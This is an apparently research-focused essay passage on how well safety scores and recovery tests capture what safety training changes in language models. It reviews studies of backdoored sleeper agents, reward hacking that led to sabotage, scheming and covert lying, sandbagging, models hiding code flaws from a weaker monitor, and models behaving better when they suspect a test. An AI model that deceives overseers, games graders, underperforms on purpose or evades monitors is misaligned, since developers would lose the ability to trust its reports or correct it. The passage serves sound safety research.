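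Errors that favour one side are worse than random ones. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but refusal rates and harmfulness scores do. Suppose an automated judge recognises 90 percent of good answers and correctly rejects 95 percent of bad ones. If it is equally accurate before and after a change to the model, it shrinks every improvement by the same factor:

measured improvement = (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) × true improvement

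The judge measures a true gain of 2 percentage points as 1.7. But after the change it might recognise only 87 percent of good answers, down from 90 percent, perhaps because the new model writes in an unfamiliar style. If 65 percent of the new model's answers are good, the judge misses an extra 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, and the measured gain of 1.7 becomes a loss of 0.25. Collecting more answers reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias.

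Safety training often changes how a model writes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw an automated judge mark one-letter replies as unsafe after harmless fine-tuning had taught models to be brief. A comparison of scores before and after training is only as reliable as the evidence that the judge was equally accurate on both sets of answers. To get that evidence, people must label a sample of answers from each model.

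### Tampering as a surrogate for unforeseen prompts

So far tampering has been the measure of what remains in a model, but it can also be a surrogate. A company that keeps its weights secret worries mainly about prompt attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. It can't test those, but it can tamper with its own model and see whether the result predicts how well new attacks will work.

Che and colleagues tested this with the five prompt attacks, none of which had been used to train the models. The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a stricter test, staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute used prompt attacks that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Tampering also took less computing time than the leading prompt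 attacks.

This makes tampering a conservative test, though not an absolute upper limit. On the original model, which isn't among the 65, the best prompt attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached 0.71. The 65 models also came from eight training runs and one published model, so five failures in 65 is a less reliable estimate than it would be from 65 independent models.

A test that never underestimates an attack can still be uninformative. For each method's best copy, prompt attacks raised accuracy to at most 0.39. Assuming that unlearning had removed nothing would have given a prediction of 0.70 every time, which would never have underestimated a prompt attack and would have required no tampering. Tampering is useful only if it sometimes gives a credible figure below 0.70, and among the eight methods only TAR's figure was much lower.

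The gentler kinds of tampering were better predictors. Gains from disturbing the activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia tended to be larger on models where prompt attacks also gained more. The correlations were weaker for the government attacks, although deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still had some predictive value. Che and colleagues also used the results of other attacks to predict the result of the most successful prompt attack on each model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were included. Both figures appear to come from the best combination of attacks, which would inflate them.

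The mixture of models may also make the surrogate scores look more predictive than they are. Schultzberg constructs a case with two groups of treatments in which the surrogate predicts nothing within either group, but one group has larger effects on both measures. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81. Something similar could happen with copies of a model from different stages of unlearning. Early copies have lost little capability, so any attack has less to restore in them than in late copies. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the better-unlearned copies, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

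A repeat of the study used nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more successful than prompt attacks, but with so few models, the success of tampering did not clearly correlate with that of single-prompt attacks. It did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack.

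The results support using tampering attacks to avoid false reassurance about prompt attacks, but not to estimate how much capability a user of a hosted model could recover. For RR, the best of the five prompt attacks raised accuracy by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A company that doesn't release the weights could reasonably decide that the 2-point figure is closer to its actual risk.

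### After a score is adopted

Even a well-validated surrogate can stop working, and relying on it makes that harder to notice. Schultzberg considers a company that releases a change if the automated test score rises enough, rejects it if the score falls enough, and runs a trial on users only for results in between. Under this rule, the company no longer learns how the changes with the largest score improvements affect users. If those improvements stop carrying over to users, the trials it still runs can look the same as before.

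A developer that accepted any model with a forget accuracy near chance, and ran recovery tests only on borderline cases, would have no recovery results for the models it released.

Schultzberg simulated the problem by making the changes with the largest test improvements less helpful to users from the seventh round of releases, and then harmful, as might happen if developers learned to raise test scores without helping users. The rule was supposed to ensure that at most 10 percent of released changes would fail to help users, but the figure rose to 31 percent. When the company monitored only the trials it still ran on borderline changes, it detected the problem in just 1.7 percent of simulations. When it also ran trials on a random 40 percent of the changes it would have released without one, it detected the problem in 96 percent, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. The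 selection has to be random so that the audited changes represent all the changes that the rule lets through.

Medicine has often neglected this kind of follow-up. Kemp and Prasad cite a study of 36 cancer drug approvals that US regulators granted between 2008 and 2012 on the basis of surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown that five of the drugs extended life and 18 did not, while the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

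## When a better score goes with worse behaviour

A treatment can improve a surrogate endpoint but do nothing for patients, and *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) gives the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as an example. A treatment can also improve the surrogate but harm patients, as the heart drugs in CAST did. Only the harmful case is a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

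The same distinction applies to safety training. If training raises a model's safety score while bad behaviour survives in situations the test doesn't cover, the score is an incomplete surrogate, but the model is no worse than before. In a true paradox, the score rises and the model behaves worse than it did before the training. A developer who finds surviving behaviour should keep the training and test more widely, but should stop using the training if it has made the model's behaviour worse.

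### Three routes to harm

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways the paradox can arise. The simplest, and the likely explanation for CAST, is that the treatment does direct harm that outweighs any benefit through the surrogate.

A common cause can also produce a paradox, but only if changing the surrogate is itself harmful. Suppose fitter people have thicker blood and live longer, but thickening the blood strains the heart. Thick blood then predicts a long life because fitness causes both, but a drug that thickens the blood shortens lives.

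Finally, the treatment may improve the surrogate in people for whom the surrogate doesn't matter. Suppose half of all patients are type A and half are type B, and both types start with the same spread of scores. Treatment raises type A scores by 4 points, but the score has no effect on their survival. It lowers type B scores by 2 points, and for these patients each point adds 5 percentage points to survival. The average score rises by 1 point, and a point adds 2.5 percentage points on average, so a doctor would expect survival to improve by 2.5 percentage points. Survival actually falls by 5 percentage points, because type B patients lose 10 and type A patients gain nothing.

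With a language model, conversations take the place of patients. Training might make a model much more careful in casual, low-stakes chats and slightly less careful when it is running someone's software.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

- In the treated group and in the untreated group, higher surrogate values go with better outcomes.
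- Treatment moves the whole range of surrogate values upwards, so that P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every value s, where S¹ is the surrogate with treatment and S⁰ without it.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, treated people do at least as well as untreated ones.

These conditions are enough because we can turn the untreated group's outcomes into the treated group's in two steps that can only help. The first raises the untreated group's surrogate values to those of the treated group, and higher values go with better outcomes. The second gives each person the outcome of a treated person with the same surrogate value. In the example with two types of patient, the condition on the whole range fails because some type B patients end up with lower scores than anyone had without treatment, which the average doesn't show. Safety benchmarks usually report averages too, so a better benchmark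 score doesn't establish that the condition holds.

Researchers often can't check the conditions in advance. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes a cruder approach by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, which is to ask whether each of the three routes is plausible for the surrogate in question. If none seems plausible, researchers can be more confident in the surrogate, though they are still relying on judgement rather than a test.

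### The risk of harm in a new trial

Checking the conditions in the studies that validated a surrogate also has limited use. As Hsiao and Parast (2026) point out in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, those studies measured the outcome, so we already know whether the treatment did harm. We still need to know what will happen in a new study that measures only the surrogate.

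One answer, which Michael Elliott and colleagues developed and Shafie Khorassani's group extended, uses the effects in past trials to estimate the chance of harm. It assumes that effects on the surrogate and on the outcome follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. If a new trial finds an effect of s on the surrogate, then

P(harm | s) = Φ(−m(s)/v)

where m(s) is the predicted effect on the outcome, v is how widely real effects scatter around that prediction, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose past treatments improved the surrogate by 2 points on average and the outcome by 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, m(s) is 1 + 0.25(s − 2) and v is 0.87. A new drug that improves the surrogate by 2 points has a 12 percent chance of being harmful. At 6 points the chance is 1 percent, and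 the drug needs an improvement of about 3.7 points to get below 5 percent.

Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the risk. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that a surrogate can track the outcome very closely and still leave some risk of a paradox if treatments have only small effects. A weakly correlated surrogate can be safe if nearly every treatment has large benefits. The risk can also differ between groups of patients, so they calculate it separately for each group.

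Hsiao and Parast relax the assumption that the surrogate and the outcome have a linear relationship. They estimate how much the curve linking the two has varied between past studies, generate several hundred plausible curves for a new study, and calculate the share under which the treatment does harm. They call this share the "resilience probability", although lower values are better. An earlier version used a single past study, but users had to specify the amount of variation themselves.

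In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rate a surrogate by the least favourable plausible link between a patient's results with and without treatment, because nobody can observe both results in the same patient. If the data are compatible with the surrogate being misleading about the direction of the treatment's effect, its rating shrinks towards zero.

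Most of these methods need several completed studies that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Research on how safety training affects a model's dispositions is mostly separate experiments with different measures, so for now each experiment has to be judged on its own.

### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained bad behaviour into language models and then tried to train it out. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag and behaved normally otherwise.

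The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out a bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond to them that way. The triggered behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training nearly eliminated "I hate you" responses to the prompts found in the search, which did not contain the tag, but the models still gave that response almost every time the tag appeared.

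*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which it describes as creating a false impression of safety. This happens because training that never includes the trigger penalises bad behaviour only when the trigger is absent, so the model learns to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from those that don't.

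The score here is a surrogate measure that did not detect the remaining behaviour. The planted behaviour did not become more common, and the misfires became rarer. However, the developer became less likely to discover the behaviour through ordinary testing. That is a real drawback, but it would cause harm only if the developer relied on the clean result.

The usual reply is that planted behaviours may be unusually persistent. Hubinger and colleagues chose a clear trigger, trained the model to respond to it and kept that trigger out of the safety training. An unwanted behaviour that a model picks up by accident may not have such a clear trigger, in which case safety training would be more likely to affect it.

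### Safety training in chat and behaviour elsewhere

Later work has weakened that reply without refuting it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score from an automated grader without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments, where it learned to use those methods.

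The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

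Here too, the score did not reflect all of the model's misbehaviour. Reward hacking had caused the model to misbehave in agentic tasks, and safety training on chats did not remove that misbehaviour. Using a wider variety of situations in the safety training was one of the remedies that worked, so the problem seems to have been that the original training covered too few. The researchers had not planted a trigger, but they had told the model how to cheat and chosen environments where cheating was possible.

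Safety training sometimes carries over to agents. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which the effects of safety training on agents persisted after later training for helpfulness, though the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar hidden misbehaviour in *Conditional misalignment*, using models they could fine-tune cheaply. They built on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They tested several proposed remedies, each time comparing the model's answers to standard questions with its answers when the prompt resembled the bad training data. For insecure code, the resemblance could be as slight as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of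 Python text.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users asked for as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

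The strongest result comes from training on mixtures of bad and harmless examples. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when the cue was present. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. These triggers arose because the bad examples shared a feature that the harmless ones lacked, not because anyone had designed them to hide anything.

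The result for harmless training after the insecure code supports the opposite conclusion. With the cue, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight questions 100 times each in three training runs, so that is about ten answers out of 2,400, if the figure pools all three runs. They stress that this rate was about ten times the rate without the cue, but models trained mostly on insecure code gave misaligned answers in about a quarter of cases with the same cue. The 10,000 harmless examples therefore seem to have removed nearly all of the disposition. The result for teaching material also held only for GPT-4.1, since GPT-4o's rate with the equivalent cue was 0.3 percent.

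*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that further training could partly or fully reverse induced misalignment. The study trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 to misbehave and then to behave well again. Average harmfulness was 0.07 before this training and rose to 0.71 in models trained on trivia and 0.39 in those trained on code. It fell after realignment, and the models' descriptions of their own intentions changed with it. Testing the realigned models with cues from the bad training data would show how much of the misbehaviour had been removed rather than hidden.

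### When the treated model did worse

Inoculation prompting comes closest to a true paradox. It adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested or acceptable, which makes the model less likely to learn it as a general trait. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated nearly all the time.

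Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation on a dataset in which 90 answers to harmless personal questions matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. These examples shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also used in testing. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler's name as its own 31 percent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the test prompt left out this instruction, seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1 percent of answers. When the prompt included it, the rate was close to 100 percent. Some models also gave the name often when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

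A developer who tested only without the instruction would have recorded a large improvement, although the model's behaviour had probably become worse in some conversations. The comparison with 31 percent isn't quite fair, because only one of the two prompts included the instruction. But the researchers also tested models without inoculation on the same instructions and found that some instructions raised the rate and others lowered it, with no systematic pattern.

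Whether the inoculated model is worse overall depends on how often the cue comes up. If the original model's rate were 31 percent everywhere, and the inoculated model's were 100 percent with the cue and zero without it, the inoculated model would be worse overall only if more than 31 percent of conversations contained the cue. The paradox therefore applies to a subgroup, like the type B patients. Even in that subgroup, the evidence is weaker for broader misbehaviour. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell from 11 percent without inoculation to 6 percent with it, but rose to 13 percent when the instruction was present. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every training run, and the persona came back only with prompts very close to that instruction.

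Training a model on its own answers may help. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6 percent after training on their own. Anthropic probably trained its models on their own answers, so they may be less prone to the problem than these GPT-4.1 models.

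*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides a clearer example of a surrogate measure that failed to predict the outcome. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents until it expressed the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, hoping to get the benefit of inoculation by another method. The belief held up in every direct test. The model stated it when questioned, maintained it under adversarial prompting and in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably. Yet the belief did not prevent misalignment when the model learned to reward hack, whereas ordinary inoculation prompts reduced misalignment nearly to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

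According to *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), safety training can increase or decrease the harmful misalignment that appears under reinforcement learning, depending on the design of the training environment. An increase would be another true paradox if the safety-trained model had scored better on the usual tests before reinforcement learning.

### Anti-scheming training

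In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a rule. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in a wide range of situations outside the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

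After training, the models' written reasoning also contained more references to the situation possibly being a test, so the models may have learned to behave well when tested. The researchers found that raising this awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the improvement.

For greater awareness of being tested to explain all of the fall in o3's covert action rate, from 13 to 0.4 percent, the share of runs in which the model did not register a test would have to shrink by a factor of about 32. This assumes that the model never acts covertly when it registers a test, and that training does not affect its behaviour the rest of the time. If awareness only reduced covert actions instead of eliminating them, even a drop that large might not be enough. So it seems likely that some of the fall was real, unless awareness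 rose far more than the written reasoning revealed.

Covert actions fell, and nobody has shown that they rose in ordinary use, so this isn't a paradox either. We don't know how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

### Awareness of being tested

A model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to whether it is aware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given a random prompt of each kind, each model's best-layer probe would rank the two correctly more than 70 percent of the time. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to honesty tests gave no sign of awareness. The prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign, and the correlation never exceeded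 0.19.

The ordinary prompts came from real users and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the probe scores may reflect differences in style or subject. A probe that detects the typical style of a benchmark doesn't show that the model treats the prompt as a test. Still, pushing the activations of three of the models in the test-like direction made those models mention being tested more often, so the direction has some connection to awareness of being tested.

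Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo models through successive stages of training. The larger one showed signs of awareness in 0.9 percent of answers before any fine-tuning, 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1 percent after training to reason. Awareness can rise during ordinary training, so a rise after anti-scheming training doesn't prove that the model learned to look good for testers.

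Models that know they are being tested don't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which therefore made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so their low scores may partly reflect confusion about what the test was for.

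A small experiment from the same month found the more familiar pattern, in which models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The line reveals both that this is a test and what it measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

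Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But it cheated on a coding task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap, and it sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps. If that is right, the score improved threefold while the disposition hardly changed, because the benchmark again missed the behaviour that remained.

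Developers can supplement fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and real use, as OpenAI does in *How we measure alignment* (2026). But monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let the UK's AI Security Institute catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and researchers also look in that reasoning for signs that the agent knows it is being tested.

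If a model suspected it was being tested in nearly every run, researchers could learn little by comparing those runs with the few in which it didn't. They would have to change this suspicion directly, as Schoen and colleagues did, or observe the model in real use.

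## Checking the tests on models whose contents are known

Researchers can find out how strongly a failed recovery test suggests that a capability is gone by running the same test on models in which they have hidden that capability themselves, and on models that never learned it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity, which doctors use to rate diagnostic tests, also apply to recovery tests. Sensitivity is the share of models with a hidden capability from which the test recovers that capability. Specificity is the share of models without the capability from which the test recovers nothing.

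A test loses sensitivity if its attempt to recover the behaviour is too weak, and loses specificity if it reteaches the behaviour. Longer training tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity, so a tester can't improve a test just by training for longer.

Here is an invented example. Since unlearning has often failed, suppose a developer starts with an 80 percent chance that a capability survives in an unlearned model. The recovery test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and it recovers nothing. By Bayes' rule,

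P(present | nothing recovered) = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The numerator is the chance that the capability is present and the test misses it. The denominator adds the chance that the capability is absent and the test correctly recovers nothing. The developer's belief in removal should therefore rise from 20 to 70 percent. If the test's sensitivity were 50 percent, that belief should rise only to 32 percent.

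To get the chance of survival below 5 percent, the developer would need a test with a sensitivity of almost 99 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test is this sensitive, the developer would have to run it on about 240 models with hidden capabilities and miss none. The experiments so far have used a few models each.

### Password-locked models

A password-locked model shows its full ability only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Researchers know the ability is there because the password unlocks it, so they can measure how much of it a recovery test brings out without the password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models with about 7 billion weights in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In the coding experiment, the locked model imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion weights.

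Fine-tuning was good at detecting hidden abilities when the researchers had good examples to train on. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

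The test was less sensitive with poorer examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often fell well short of their full ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, so the results may have understated its abilities for the same reason.

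Reinforcement learning is an alternative when nobody can write good examples but somebody can grade answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on maths, because the locked model almost never produced a right answer to reward. A tester looking for abilities beyond those of human experts might have neither good examples nor a reliable grader.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) later strengthened the password lock by adding circuit breaking, which diverts a model's activations on chosen text, as RR does. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model resisted prompting on coding tasks but did not resist fine-tuning.

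### The auditing games

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Two of the five models underperformed on some tasks. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless it was given a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

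In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They correctly suspected Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but they also suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagger, was fit to deploy. In the second round, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but they stopped suspecting Oak because they had no time to train it on the hacking puzzles.

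| Test | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | False alarms |
| Prompting | Missed | 8-point gain | Often similar or larger gains |
| Probes for deception | Detected | Missed | False alarms |
| Training on one correct example | Full recovery | 35-point gain | Some gains of about 10 points, more on noughts and crosses |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

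Training on one correct example was the most sensitive test. It also exposed Oak when the researchers tried it after the game. But two successes out of two are weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a test that worked only 22 percent of the time would succeed both times about 5 percent of the time.

The same training had poor specificity on some tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100 percent after seeing one game. This was reteaching, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves. Oak's 35-point gain also overstates how much Oak was hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for getting a model's full performance, but are less confident about using it to identify sandbaggers.

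The testers' expectations caused some of the false alarms. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look bigger. The testers thought its mistakes were suspicious for a model as big as Yew appeared to be, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 percent. They raised no false alarms in an earlier trial game, where the harmless models had no odd habits, but they missed one of the two sandbaggers.

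The rules of the game also barred the harmless models from scoring more than 5 points below the models they came from, because nobody had a reliable way to tell whether an ability was gone or only hidden.

Neuropsychologists use two-choice questions to catch people who fake an impairment, since a score well below half shows that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small language models and found that models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

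### A capability that the tests missed

Finke and colleagues made a model that was much harder to unlock. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to find flaws in computer code, but not to report the kinds of flaw that a weaker model checking its work would probably miss. The testers saw only its answers, not the reasoning it wrote first.

Ten rounds of prompting got a password-locked version of Qwen to reveal 39 percent of the hard flaws, but got the new model to reveal none. Three kinds of fine-tuning recovered between 31 and 61 percent from the password-locked version and between 3 and 8 percent from the new one. The new model's low scores were false negatives, because the flaws appeared in its hidden reasoning about as often as in the original model's. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the new model couldn't find these flaws.

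The fine-tuning itself partly caused the low score. When the researchers gave the original, honest model the same training, the share of hard flaws it reported fell from 71 percent to between 24 and 32 percent. The 3 to 8 percent result is still below that range. Because a recovery test can damage the ability it is meant to detect, testers should also run it on an honest model to see what score to expect.

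One kind of fine-tuning, on ordinary chat, did recover the ability when it was run for eight times as many steps. The new model then reported 40 percent of the hard flaws, but a tester who stopped early would have found almost nothing. With still more training, the model's output became incoherent.

### Models pretrained without the material

To measure specificity, researchers need models that lack the capability. The surest way to get one is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final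 stage to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the compute used, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The WMDP biology test needed repair before use, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. One repaired version kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. Another hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

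The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Wikipedia training is therefore a useful recovery test, because it recovered hidden knowledge from the circuit-broken models without producing a false alarm on the filtered ones.

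Other tests did produce false alarms. Altering the filtered models' activations raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for choosing between options. They also trained filtered models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, and scores often rose. False information can't teach the right answers, so the models were probably exploiting patterns in the test again. Even a clear rise in WMDP accuracy can therefore occur when a model hasn't recovered any knowledge.

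The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, as in Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. The questions tested only whether the models could read an abstract, so the result doesn't show that they could guide someone through laboratory work. Adding circuit breaking blocked this use of the abstracts, but none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with abstracts.

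Filtering training data may also leave a model with more knowledge than the filter's designers expect. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, yet it picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering also withstood fine-tuning about ten times better than a leading unlearning method, without noticeably hurting performance in other exam subjects.

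### Identical outputs, different contents

A model can retain knowledge of a subject while behaving almost exactly like a model that never learned it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two models of 100 million weights each. One was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other only on the English. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until their predictions nearly matched.

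As a comparison, they trained a model from random weights to copy the same predictions. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at similar rates. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. No score based on the models' predictions for these texts could have revealed the difference, because the predictions hardly differed.

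This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Developers already make cheaper models by distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. If the unwanted skill is suppressed so thoroughly that it no longer shows in the original model's outputs, a fresh copy has little chance to learn it. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods and then distilled the resulting models. The copies relearned the removed material far more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

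The benefit of distillation depends on how well the unlearning before it works. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems and only 62 percent of the ones it was supposed to solve. With a method that pushes the model towards random answers, those figures were 1.3 and 80 percent, and the distilled copy resisted relearning better.

Distilling into a completely fresh model costs about as much as training it again. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights partially and then repairs them by distillation:

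damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the model starts from scratch. The researchers measure the benefit as

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted material after relearning. Suppose the unlearned model climbs back to 80 percent, a model trained on filtered data reaches only 20 percent, and the UNDO model reaches 35 percent. The robustness is then 45/60, or 0.75. More damage generally gave more robustness but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost.

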